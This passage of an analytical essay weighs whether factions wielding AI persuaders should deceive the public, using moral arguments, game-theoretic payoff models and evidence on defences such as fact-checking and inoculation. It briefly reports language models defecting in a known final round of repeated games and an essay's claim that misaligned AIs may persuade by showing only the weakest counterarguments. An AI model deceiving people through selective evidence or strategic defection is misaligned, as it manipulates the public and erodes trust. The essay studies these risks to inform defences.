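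Fairness requires people to do their part only if others are doing theirs. A rival's manipulation may not end the animal advocates' duty, because many other people are still doing their part. The advocates depend on veterinary scientists who report their results honestly and on members of the public who answer surveys truthfully, and these people belong to the audience that the advocates would deceive.

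Bok's test for an exception is whether a reasonable public, including people of very different allegiances, would accept the reasons for the lie. She wants would-be liars to consult others because their own viewpoint is unreliable. Fullinwider explains that liars easily convince themselves their cause is good, but the people they deceive hardly ever agree. A reasonable public might accept lying to a fraudster to expose a fraud, but it is much harder to see why it would let any faction that feels threatened deceive the public itself. In a passage quoted in a 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Bok calls the idea of a democracy deceiving its citizens for their own good "a self-contradictory notion". She allows an exception only where the people have genuinely consented to the deceit.

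She warns that once people label others as enemies with no right to the truth, they stop looking for alternatives to lying. The danger grows when a low opinion of the people they deceive seems to justify the lies.

Military ethics makes a similar distinction between the enemy and the public. John Mark Mattox (1998), in *The Ethics of Military Deception*, observes that people admire a general who tricks a wartime enemy but rarely if ever grant a democratic government the right to deceive its own citizens, even for an apparently good aim. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, since the Pentagon's secret vaccine campaign was retaliation against China but deceived Filipinos. John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* claims that leaders seldom lie to other countries and are more inclined to lie to their own people. The New Rambler Review's *The Bodyguard of Lies* describes the book's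 claims as hypotheses with enough historical support to be worth testing, so they are suggestive at most.

Of these arguments, only duty applies fully to a faction that is certain of its values and certain it will never be caught. Its weakness is that other people, or animals, may suffer because of the faction's honesty. Korsgaard herself finds it "grotesque" to tell the murderer the truth and then disclaim responsibility for the result. Her ban on deceiving bystanders does not excuse a faction from fighting the rival by every honest means. A faction that judges actions only by their consequences will not accept the ban.

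### The possibility of being wrong

Such a faction still has to consider that its values may be mistaken, in which case winning would be a disaster by its own standards. An illustration with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that exactly one of the two factions has the right values, and that they compete only once. Let p be the probability that the animal advocates assign to being the ones who are right. Assume also that:

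- if both sides are honest, the right side wins with probability 0.65, because better arguments have some advantage;
- a lone manipulator wins with probability 0.7, whether it is right or wrong;
- if both sides manipulate, each wins with probability 0.5.

If both sides are honest, the right values win with probability 0.65, whatever p is. If only the advocates manipulate, the right values win when the advocates are right and win, or when they are wrong and lose. The probability of this is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which exceeds 0.65 only if p is greater than 0.875.

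If the opponents are already manipulating and the advocates stay honest, the advocates win with probability 0.3. If p is the probability the advocates assign to being right, the right values then win with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p. If the advocates match their opponents by manipulating too, that probability is 0.5. Matching is therefore better whenever the advocates think they are more likely right than wrong (p > 0.5).

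| Advocates' confidence (p) | Rival honest: stay honest | Rival honest: manipulate | Rival manipulates: stay honest | Rival manipulates: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

*Probability that the right values win*

Against an honest rival, manipulation replaces a debate that already favours whoever is right. If the advocates are right, manipulating raises their chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.7, a gain of only 5 percentage points. If they are wrong, it cuts the right side's chance from 0.65 to 0.3, a loss of 35 points. Manipulating is therefore worthwhile only if they are more than seven times as likely to be right as wrong. When the rival already manipulates, the debate no longer favours whoever is right. Matching the rival then raises the right side's chance by 20 points if the advocates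 are right and lowers it by 20 if they are wrong. Doubt about one's own values is thus a strong reason not to manipulate first, but a weak reason not to retaliate.

The threshold of 0.875 depends on how well an honest debate works. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the truth about values will reliably emerge. If the right side won an honest contest only 55% of the time, the advocates would need to be only 62.5% confident to manipulate first. More powerful manipulation also lowers the threshold. If a lone manipulator won 90% of the time, about 69% confidence would be enough. Even if manipulation never failed, the advocates would have to be more than 65% confident, because they would be replacing a public debate that gets the answer right 65% of the time with their own judgement. This argument for restraint therefore weakens as AI persuasion improves, but it does not disappear.

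The calculation also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. The advocates may object that wrongly ignoring animals would mean vast suffering, while wrongly protecting them would only make food more expensive. If the choice matters ten times as much when they are right as when they are wrong, they should manipulate an honest rival once p exceeds about 0.41. They could then be manipulating for values they thought were probably mistaken. A faction that believes the stakes are enormous can justify almost anything this way, and its estimate of the stakes comes from the same outlook whose reliability is in doubt.

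Overconfidence is a further problem. If both factions are 90% sure, at least one is badly wrong, since they cannot both be right. Suppose that factions claiming 90% confidence are in fact right 70% of the time. A faction that manipulates first would expect to give the right values a 66% chance of prevailing but would actually give them a 58% chance, which is worse than in the honest debate it replaced. This strengthens Bok's case for consulting people outside the faction, who are less likely to share its reasons for feeling certain.

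The model so far omits an important factor, the possibility of correcting a mistake later. Suppose that if only one side manipulates, public judgement stays sound enough to have a 20% chance of reversing a wrong result, but if both sides do, there is no such chance. If the opponents manipulate, the right values eventually prevail with probability 0.76 − 0.32p if the advocates stay honest, and still 0.5 if they match. Matching is then better only if p, the advocates' confidence that they are right, is above 81%, instead of 50%. But if the contest ends in lock-in, nobody can reverse the result and the threshold returns to 50%. The prospect of a permanent outcome therefore strengthens the case for retaliation in this model.

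The model leaves out the wrong done to the people deceived, and it assumes that one faction is simply right. Both may be partly right, and an honest debate might produce a better view than either started with. Factions competing through manipulation would have little reason to look for such a view. The model also needs a definition of "right". A faction that denies objective moral facts can take it to mean "what we would endorse after fuller reflection", but a faction that doesn't care what it would endorse on reflection has no reason to worry about being wrong in this sense.

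### Self-interest over time

A faction with no such doubts may still find that manipulation damages its own cause. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman notes that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. He quotes a rule for acting with integrity proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he considers each action, he pretends that choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

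If the animal advocates applied this rule to their staged video, they would have to consider what would have happened if everyone had known all along that they use staged videos. Viewers would have dismissed the video and doubted the advocates' genuine veterinary evidence too. A policy of lying only when rivals lie does little better, because the public would distrust the advocates most when rivals were lying, which is when the advocates would most need to be believed.

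The pretence looks unrealistic, since most people never learn what a campaign has done in secret. Christiano replies that reputations depend on much more than proven offences. People judge a group by its past behaviour, by how similar groups have behaved, and by small signs of its character. Secrecy also helps less than it seems to. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5%, each discovery may do about ten times as much damage, because people infer that they missed many other offences. The average damage per offence would then be roughly unchanged.

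This reasoning works best for a group with a reputation to protect. It hardly applies to the Dry Alabama page, whose teetotallers were fictitious and which had no reputation outside the deception. The damage from discovery is also limited, since a faction can lose no more credibility than it has. If it expects to win before anyone finds out, even a tenfold loss may come too late to matter. The rule also allows some lies. Christiano says that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal what he wanted to hide. He is also willing to retaliate against people who wrong him because they expect to get away with it, even when doing so leaves him worse off. He therefore argues for being predictably good to deal with, which falls short of unconditional restraint. He also wants his behaviour to encourage good behaviour in others, which matters more to the case for reciprocity.

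Lost credibility hurts most when a faction has something true to report. The New York Review of Books points out in its review of Bok that patients who know doctors lie to them will not believe a doctor who truthfully calls a tumour benign. The animal advocates would face the same disbelief if they had used fabricated footage for years and then discovered a real abuse. Honest groups campaigning for the same cause could lose trust too, although they had no say in the deception and gained nothing from it.

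The review recounts a historical test of these predictions, Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. Johnson presented himself as the candidate of peace and his opponent, Barry Goldwater, as the man who would drag the United States deeper into Vietnam. In September a State Department memorandum advised signalling energy to the South Vietnamese and restraint to American voters, giving as one reason that there was too little time before the election to rebut distorted accounts of what the government was doing. Officials could thus justify to themselves misleading voters as a defence against opponents who would mislead those voters first. The bombing campaign Operation Rolling Thunder began early the next year.

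Johnson won, and within four years he had to give up public life. The reviewer says that people had grown tired of their leaders' lies and half-truths. That fits the prediction that deceivers lose credibility, but the war itself was also killing people and driving away supporters, and the episode doesn't show how much of the anger was at the deception and how much was at the war. It also shows why a faction might accept losing credibility. The deception helped to secure, or at least did not prevent, four years of control over policy, and the public's disillusion did not undo the escalation. If a faction could make its victory permanent in that time, losing credibility afterward would not threaten it.

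Manipulation can also harm a faction that is never exposed, because of the people it attracts. Those who joined the animal advocates because of a staged video of a caged hen have learned to hate cages. If research later showed that overcrowded barns cause more suffering, the leaders might find that these members insisted on campaigning against cages anyway. Members who had followed the veterinary evidence could change their minds more easily. Counting recruits therefore overstates the benefit of manipulation, at least for a faction that needs its supporters to apply its values to new questions, though a faction that needs their votes only once loses little.

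Leaders may come to believe their own propaganda. Brian Martin (2017), in *The Deceptive Activist*, writes that people who repeat a lie many times often start to believe it. To support the broader claim that people can come to believe in things that never happened, he cites a well-known 1995 experiment in which participants remembered words that had not been on the lists they studied. The experiment is evidence that memory is unreliable, but it falls well short of showing that a campaign team will forget that it staged a video. Martin also thinks that deception can sometimes serve worthwhile purposes.

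A gradual change in what a faction is willing to excuse seems more likely than outright forgetting. In Bok's account, as described in the New York Review of Books, doctors who accept harmless placebos may come to deceive patients in experiments, each time with the excuse that the patients are too ignorant or too upset to be told the truth. A faction that thinks this way about voters can use the same excuse to ignore their objections. If its staff learn which messages convert people and stop asking which are accurate, its leaders may lose the ability to find out that they are wrong. This can happen even if no one outside detects the manipulation, so the danger remains for a faction that dismisses the risk to its reputation because it expects to win permanent control before anyone catches it.

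## The case for restraint as long as rivals reciprocate

Reciprocity gives a faction's rivals a reason to change, because the faction will stop restraining itself if they cheat. They have no such reason if it stays honest whatever they do. Reciprocity would therefore answer Cord's claim that our choice of weapons has no effect on the enemy's, if the two sides meet repeatedly and each can find out what the other has done.

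### Norms without an enforcer

Alexander begins his reply to Cord with truces. Catholics and Protestants killed one another and later tried to outlaw one another's worship, and both did better once they agreed to stop. He acknowledges the objection that governments enforce peace agreements and constitutional rights, but nobody enforces a promise not to spread malicious lies. His Slate Star Codex essay describes two ways such a norm can survive anyway.

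He calls one of them "reciprocal communitarianism". People who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return form a community, and its members do so well together that outsiders either accept its rules or lose ground to it. His example is his own blog, where people who want good discussion have to give up intellectual dishonesty.

He calls the other "divine grace", a joking name for something he admits he cannot fully explain. People inherit a norm and maintain it, largely by punishing the occasional violator. Alexander thinks that even political lies show such a norm. A Republican claimed that his opponent had voted with Obama's economic policies 97% of the time, when the figure covered all votes, not only economic ones. The claim was false, but the politician had misused a real statistic instead of inventing one. Alexander wants people to shun those who misuse real figures too,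 so that fewer kinds of lies are acceptable.

Both routes are less likely to work in a contest for public support. The blog can exclude dishonest commenters from something they want, but a faction with AI persuaders can reach voters without anyone's permission. Excluding that faction hurts it only if it needs something from honest factions, such as their votes in a coalition. Alexander also concedes that a community must already have suitable norms before it can rely on them, and that Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently had little success. His favourable examples, including Gandhi and the early Christians, are all successes, so they don't show how often such restraint fails.

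One of Alexander's examples of divine grace may have a more ordinary explanation. He presents the Christmas celebrations that British and German soldiers shared during the First World War as spontaneous. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained that the war's many informal truces arose because the same units faced each other for weeks. Each unit could answer shelling with shelling, so each had a reason to hold its fire.

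A norm that depends on punishment also needs rules about who may punish. Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* proposes that people should not treat others harshly on their own initiative, though they may argue for a collective decision to do so. Alexander compares libel law with a gang that beats up anyone who offends its leader. Both punish insults, but people can read the law and learn what to avoid. Coordinated punishment should also be rarer, because a majority is harder to rouse than one person.

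Alexander treats coordination as only a minimum requirement, since majorities can agree on injustice, and he suggests constitutional guarantees as further protection for minorities. One of his readers, Eric Rall, adds that coordination lets governments take far more in tax than thieves could ever steal, so the total harm may be larger even if each act does less. Applied to the two factions, the requirement would stop the advocates from retaliating until they had agreed with others on what counts as manipulation, who decides, and what the penalty is. But if the factions agreed to retaliate by deceiving the public, they would meet the requirement and still wrong the voters, who had no part in the agreement.

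In *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, Gabriel Alfour (2023) objects that Alexander's original essay confuses breaking the norms of civilisation with being unpleasant. Opposing lawyers attack each other's case as hard as they can while following the same rules, and the judge learns more because they do. Researchers who are too polite to criticise bad work allow it to stand. A pact of honesty between the factions should therefore permit unpleasantness. The advocates can publish a harsh but accurate attack on the egg industry without breaking the pact, and they will need to be unpleasant enough to accuse a cheat in public.

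### How repetition can make honesty pay

In one round of the original game, a lone manipulator gets 55, two honest factions get 50 each and two manipulators get 40 each. Now suppose the factions compete over repeated rounds, such as successive election campaigns. After each round, another follows with probability δ (delta). If a faction manipulates, its rival detects it in the same round with probability q. Both factions stay honest until one of them detects manipulation, after which both manipulate in every later round.

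A faction that is considering whether to cheat can compare the gain with the expected loss:

1. Manipulating now brings 55 instead of 50, a gain of 5.
2. If the rival detects it, the faction gets 40 instead of 50 in every later round, a loss of 10 each time.
3. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ).
4. Since detection has probability q, the expected loss is 10qδ/(1 − δ).
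5. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 10qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10qδ ≥ 5 − 5δ, and therefore δ ≥ 5/(5 + 10q).

The same condition applies to a faction that plans to manipulate in every round until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice each time. The condition requires that the contest be expected to last at least 1/(2q) rounds after the present one.

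| Chance of detection per round (q) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Expected further rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 25 |

Covert AI persuasion is likely to lower q, because rivals cannot easily check personalised private conversations, especially if the chatbots hide who is paying for them. An honest faction that gets 35 instead of 50 may suspect foul play, but campaigns also fail for many other reasons. The detection rates in the table are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate for AI persuaders.

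AI may also increase the reward for cheating. If a lone manipulator could win 70 supporters instead of 60, its payoff would be 65 and its gain from cheating would triple to 15. The number of further rounds needed would triple too, from 5 to 15 when q is 0.1.

Expected lock-in lowers δ, because a permanent victory leaves no later rounds in which rivals can punish manipulation. If each round carries a 30% chance of lock-in, δ can be at most 0.7, and honesty is the better strategy only if rivals detect at least 21% of manipulation. At a 50% chance, they must detect at least half. Above two thirds, manipulation is the better strategy even if rivals always detect it.

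A known deadline is even worse for restraint. In the last round, neither faction has future cooperation to protect, so both manipulate. Knowing this, neither has a reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can happen even without a fixed final date, as long as both sides can work out when the future will have become too short to matter. The entry considers it implausible, though, that real people could calculate the exact day and know that everyone else had done the same. A widely believed forecast of when lock-in will arrive would make the calculation a little easier.

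People in laboratories respond to how long a game is likely to last. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) summarises experiments in which each round had a fixed chance of being the last. When the game was likely to end soon and the reward for cheating was large, 70% to 90% of the strategies people used were closest to constant defection. When games were longer and the temptation smaller, more people cooperated as long as their partner did.

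Some AI systems react even more sharply than people do to knowing which round is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play economic games, including prisoner's dilemmas that the models knew would last ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. The leading models played only one trial in each pairing, so the individual percentages are imprecise, and choosing between two lettered options is very different from running a campaign. But if factions let AI systems choose their tactics, a system's honesty in early rounds will be weak evidence of how it would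 behave in a round it believed to be the last.

### False alarms

Honest factions can also appear to be manipulating people. The opponents might mistake an error in a veterinary study for fabrication, or blame the advocates for a fake video posted by a stranger. Suppose that each honest side causes a false alarm in 5% of rounds. The chance of no false alarm in a round is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Under a rule of permanent retaliation, the pact therefore has almost a 10% chance of ending in any round, and it lasts about ten rounds on average even if nobody manipulates anyone.

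False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a faction has less to lose by breaking a pact that will soon collapse anyway. If the contest is certain to continue and there are no false alarms, a detection rate of 10% is more than enough to keep both sides honest. With false alarms, the pact is worth 10 points a round for about ten rounds, or roughly 103 points in total. A faction that manipulates once raises the chance of collapse in that round from 9.75% to 14.5%. That increase of 4.75 percentage points reduces its expected score by about 4.9 points, slightly less than the 5 it gains by cheating. Permanent retaliation therefore fails to deter manipulation at this detection rate, however long the contest is likely to last.

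### Forgiveness

Axelrod's best-known work was on rules that forgive. He invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won a first tournament with 14 entries and a second with 63, even though the later entrants knew how it had won. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, resuming cooperation as soon as its opponent did, and being easy for opponents to understand.

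In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, so its original victory was not just luck. But it played in a friendly field, where players cooperated 75% of the time and many entrants had apparently designed their programs to work well with it. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. They add that this test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

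A single mistake can start a feud between two factions that play tit for tat. If the advocates wrongly believe that their opponents have manipulated, they manipulate in the next round. The opponents retaliate in the round after that, when the advocates have returned to honesty, and the two sides keep taking turns. Each then alternates between 55 and 35, averaging 45 instead of 50. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds in a mathematical model that any error removes the advantage of repetition for inflexible strategies that respond only to the other side's last move. Similar strategies that also respond to their own side's last move keep some of the advantage if errors are rare.

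One remedy is to wait for two violations in a row before retaliating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that did this beat tit for tat in a tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Another remedy is atonement, in which a player that knows it has defected by mistake cooperates more than usual afterwards. A faction could atone for a false claim by correcting it as prominently as it made it.

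A third remedy is to forgive some violations at random. The entry gives Per Molander's formula for the highest rate of forgiveness that does not invite exploitation, which is two thirds with the payoffs used here. When a faction retaliates for one round, an honest rival gets 35 instead of 50. A one-in-three chance of losing 15 exactly cancels the gain of 5 from cheating, so the faction can forgive the other two thirds of violations.

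But this assumes that the faction sees every violation. If it detects only a third of them, it has to punish every one it detects. If it detects fewer, a single round of retaliation cannot deter cheating even in a contest that is almost certain to continue. The total penalty has to be at least 5/q, where q is the detection rate. At a 10% rate, that is 50 points, which the cheat would lose over five rounds of mutual manipulation. At 2%, it is 250 points, which would take twenty-five rounds. Rare detection therefore requires long punishments, which do the most harm to the innocent when there is a false alarm.

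Judging rivals on a longer record helps only if detection is reasonably good. Over 50 rounds, an honest faction with a 5% false alarm rate would cause between two and three alarms on average. A faction that manipulated in every round and had a 10% chance of detection each time would average five, which an honest faction could easily reach through bad luck. If the chance of detection were 50%, the manipulator would cause about 25 alarms, and a much shorter record would be enough to identify it. Investigators who can raise the chance of detection therefore help a pact more than fine-tuning its rule for forgiveness does.

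AI agents may also be poor at forgiving. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of its opponents' defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after 4.5%, far less often than a generous version of tit for tat would. Models' willingness to cooperate also changes between versions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's models were so cooperative that they did disastrously against hostile opponents, yet Affonso reports that cooperation among the company's small models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. A faction that had learned how its rival's system responds to retaliation might have to learn this again after an upgrade.

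### Gradual concessions and gradual penalties

The reciprocity described so far starts from honesty. If both factions already manipulate, each gets 40, and whichever stops first drops to 35 while the other rises to 55. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of a similar position in the nuclear arms race. One side announces a small concession that the other can verify, carries it out on schedule and invites a response without demanding one in advance. It keeps taking small steps for a while even if the rival is slow to answer, retains enough strength to defend itself, and makes larger concessions only as the rival reciprocates.

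The animal advocates might begin by publishing every conversation that their persuaders hold in one region. If this removes a tenth of their manipulation and the payoffs change in proportion, they lose 0.5 points a round. If the opponents match it, each side gains 1 point a round instead. A one-round trial would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a response were only 5%, provided that the mutual concession lasted ten rounds. But the opponents gain 1.5 points a round from a concession they do not match, so the advocates must be willing to withdraw it eventually. Small steps limit the advocates' losses while they learn how a rival will respond, but a rival that expects lock-in soon may still prefer to benefit from the concession without matching it.

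Elinor Ostrom found the same gradualism in penalties when she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations (*Governing the Commons*, 1990). The successful ones typically imposed a light penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. Their monitors were users of the resource or people who answered to the users. A light first penalty does little damage if the accused is innocent, and it shows everyone that someone is watching.

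After a first alarm, the accused faction might have to explain itself publicly and correct any error. After a second, independent inspectors might examine its AI system's instructions and conversation records. Only a proven pattern would lead to exclusion. A false alarm would cause an honest faction some embarrassment and a few days' work. A guilty faction would be more likely to be caught after each alarm, because the inspectors can see instructions and records that its rivals could not.

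On some of the canals Ostrom described, farmers took water in turn, so the one waiting could see whether the one before him took too much. Rival factions can't watch each other this way because AI persuaders talk to people in private. Factions could partly make up for this by giving inspectors access to their records, but that works only for groups that agree to it, and a covert campaign has no listed owner to inspect.

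### Punishing a rival without deceiving the public

In the repeated game above, each faction punishes the other by manipulating voters, who have done nothing wrong. The calculation does not require this, because any large enough expected loss will deter a cheat.

An exposed manipulator loses some of the supporters it won by deceit. Other factions can also exclude it from debates and joint statements, or refuse to vote for its bills. Suppose exposure wins back three of the ten supporters the opponents took, and exclusion takes another 4 points a round from them. If they carry on manipulating, they get 57 − 5 − 4 = 48, less than the 50 they would get from mutual honesty. The advocates get 38, 2 less than they would get by matching, but the public faces one dishonest campaign instead of two. An exposed manipulator would then do better to stop, if the other side allows it back. Deterring the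 first offence is harder, because the total expected penalty still has to reach 5/q.

Alexander suggests directing these penalties at people who claim to be honest. In his Slate Star Codex essay he sees little point in another article refuting creationists, since anyone still listening to them is unlikely to care. A writer whom honest people trust has more to lose, and does more harm by deceiving them. Exposure and exclusion have little effect on a disposable front such as the Dry Alabama page, because it has little to lose. For the penalties to work, investigators have to trace the page to an organisation with allies and a reputation.

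Exclusion also hurts the factions that impose it. A party that refuses to work with an exposed manipulator may lose a law it badly wants, and each member of a coalition would rather leave enforcement to the others. A faction can also use false accusations to get everyone else to shun an honest rival. This danger gives Alexander's rule about coordination a practical purpose. If factions agree in advance on standards of evidence and an independent judge, a false accuser has to persuade someone other than its own supporters.

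A faction that uses only these penalties stays honest with the public whatever its rivals do, so it is not practising reciprocity in the strict sense. Everything else, including its votes and its willingness to share a platform, depends on how those rivals behave. Someone who accepts Korsgaard's ban on deceiving bystanders can adopt this policy without contradiction. However, the faction's threats are weaker than those of one prepared to manipulate in return, and they may not influence a rival that needs nothing from anyone.

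### A rival who expects to lose an honest contest

All these calculations assume that both sides prefer mutual honesty to mutual manipulation, but a faction with poor arguments may not. If honest debate would give the advocates 65 supporters and their opponents 35 in each round, and mutual manipulation would give the opponents 40, then the threat of a return to mutual manipulation would not deter the opponents, even with better detection or a longer contest.

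Agreement is easier when neither side is sure which has the stronger case. A faction that gives itself a chance p of having the stronger case expects 65p + 35(1 − p), or 35 + 30p, from an honest debate. This is at least 40 if p is one sixth or more. Most factions think better of their arguments than that, so they expect to do well in an honest debate because of the same overconfidence that makes manipulation look safe. The advocates should therefore propose a pact before the important studies come in, while both sides still expect the evidence to favour them.

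Once the opponents know that they would lose, the advocates have to offer them something. Mutual honesty is worth 100 points in total, 20 more than mutual manipulation. If the advocates give the opponents between 5 and 25 points a round, both factions do better than under mutual manipulation. A transfer of 15 would leave each with 50, as in the original game. Even then, the opponents would be harder to keep honest than before. If a lone manipulator still wins 60 supporters whatever its arguments are worth, cheating raises the opponents' payoff by 20 instead of 5. At a 10% detection rate, they would need to expect 20 further rounds, rather than 5, for honesty to be the better choice.

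A faction can't transfer its supporters to a rival, so it has to offer something else. The advocates could promise that if they win the debate about cages, the state will compensate farmers and give them ten years to convert their barns. Alexander offers a similar guarantee to feminists who fear what research on sex differences might find. If they join an honest discussion and lose, he and others will still defend the equal dignity of people of every gender, which he calls a "consolation prize".

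Paying rivals not to cheat may lead other groups to threaten manipulation so that they get paid too. Guaranteeing compensation to whichever side loses an honest debate is safer than making a private deal with whoever makes the most credible threat, because the guarantee rewards taking part honestly. After lock-in, the winners no longer need the losers' cooperation and may withhold the compensation, so the losers should want it in advance or written into institutions that the winners cannot later change.

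In some disputes, the two sides have nothing to trade. If the advocates regard every cage as intolerable and the opponents regard any restriction on farming as tyranny, a compromise on cages would give each side something it considers worthless. The advocates would then have to rely on penalties alone. To deter opponents who get 35 points a round from honesty and 55 from being the only side to manipulate, the penalties would have to exceed 20 points a round, even if every violation were detected.

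## The case for protecting the audience instead

Penalties deter only rivals that can be caught and have something to lose. Protecting the audience doesn't depend on either condition. If most voters can recognise a staged video, it wins few supporters whoever made it, and the advocates don't have to identify the culprit or trust anyone's promise not to manipulate.

### How much a defence must block

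In the original game, a lone manipulator wins 10 extra supporters, which is worth more than the 5 points it loses through damage to public judgement. Suppose that defensive tools block 60% of that gain. The manipulator then wins 54 supporters instead of 60, and the payoffs become:

| | Opponents stay honest | Opponents manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Advocates stay honest** | 50, 50 | 41, 49 |
| **Advocates manipulate** | 49, 41 | 40, 40 |

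The advocates now do better by staying honest, scoring 50 rather than 49 against an honest rival and 41 rather than 40 against a manipulator. Any defence that blocks more than half of the gain from manipulation has this effect. If it turns mutual manipulation into mutual honesty, the advocates' payoff rises from 40 to 50, so they would benefit from providing the defence alone if it took less than 10 points a round from them, although their opponents would benefit equally without contributing.

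If AI persuaders let a lone manipulator win 20 extra supporters, the defence must block more than three quarters of them. A weaker defence can still support a pact. Blocking 40% of the original gain cuts the net gain from cheating from 5 points to 1. With a 10% chance of detection, honesty is then the better choice if the factions expect one further round, instead of the five needed without the defence.

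These figures assume that the defence leaves the damage to public judgement unchanged, which is unlikely if fewer people believe the lies. If the damage also falls by 60%, each manipulator reduces both sides' scores by 2 points instead of 5. A lone manipulator then gets 54 − 2 = 52, which is again better than staying honest. Everyone is still better off than without the defence, because when both sides manipulate, each loses 4 points instead of 10. But if the expense of producing and spreading the lies is equivalent to 3 points, the lone manipulator ends up with 49 and would have done better to stay honest.

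In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes gave an early list of possible defences. She suggested that AI systems could filter manipulative material out of what people read. People could also learn critical thinking and have a way to check that they were talking to a human, and society could put disclaimers on manipulative systems or ban them. She also wanted developers to train their models to be truthful and neutral, which raises the separate matter of rules for AI companies. Since then, companies have released some of these tools, and researchers have tested others in experiments.

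### Fact-checking and rapid rebuttal

False stories about a dramatic event often spread before anyone has the evidence to refute them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could reduce belief in such stories in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. They recruited 472 and 1,042 Americans, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about these events. Each participant described a theory in their own words and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Google's Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of the theory. Others read a list of 15 facts or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

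A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by roughly 7 points more than the chat about pets did, and by about 6 points more than the list. This suggests that answering a person's own reasons helps, as well as supplying facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so Gemini relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how little anyone knew. The evidence that these effects last is weaker. Two months after the first study, participants who had received the rebuttal were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. But a month after the Kirk study, the rebuttal had no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church.

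An effect of 7 points weakens a belief without removing it, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to have such conversations is a substantial challenge. The tool can also spread its own errors. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

The researchers told Gemini which conclusion to argue for, so a faction could easily misuse this method. Costello and colleagues hope that the method would fail against a real conspiracy if evidence of the conspiracy were available. But if the egg industry had hidden studies of hens' suffering, it could use the same kind of chatbot to reassure the public before the studies came out. Costello and colleagues note that bad actors might also use the method to strengthen belief in emerging conspiracy theories, as earlier research has shown AI can do with old ones.

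Many people already ask AI to check facts. On X, users can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether it is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had rated, Grok's verdict agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because experts disagree this much, a single confident verdict is often open to dispute. The bots' answers also tend to reach small audiences, and some users tag a bot to mock a post rather than to check it.

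Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) suggests that these preferences may influence the corrections people receive. Each faction could therefore build a fact-checker for its own supporters. It could mislead them without falsifying any verdicts, by checking its rival's claims more often than its own.

Fact-checkers are most likely to miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Suppose the opponents publicise one genuine study in which caged hens lived longer and leave out ten in which they suffered more. Anyone who asks Grok whether the claim is true may get a correct "yes", which the opponents can quote in their next advertisement. A good rebuttal would have to mention the other ten studies. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*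 suggests that AI persuasion will often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. In its main example, a politician asks an AI for counterarguments to what it has told him, and it gives him only the weakest ones.

### Warning people in advance

Educators can teach people how manipulation works before they meet it, rather than correcting each lie. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that exposure to weak versions of an argument could build resistance to stronger ones, as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that ran 90-second videos about scapegoating, false dilemmas and emotional language as YouTube ads. The videos reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

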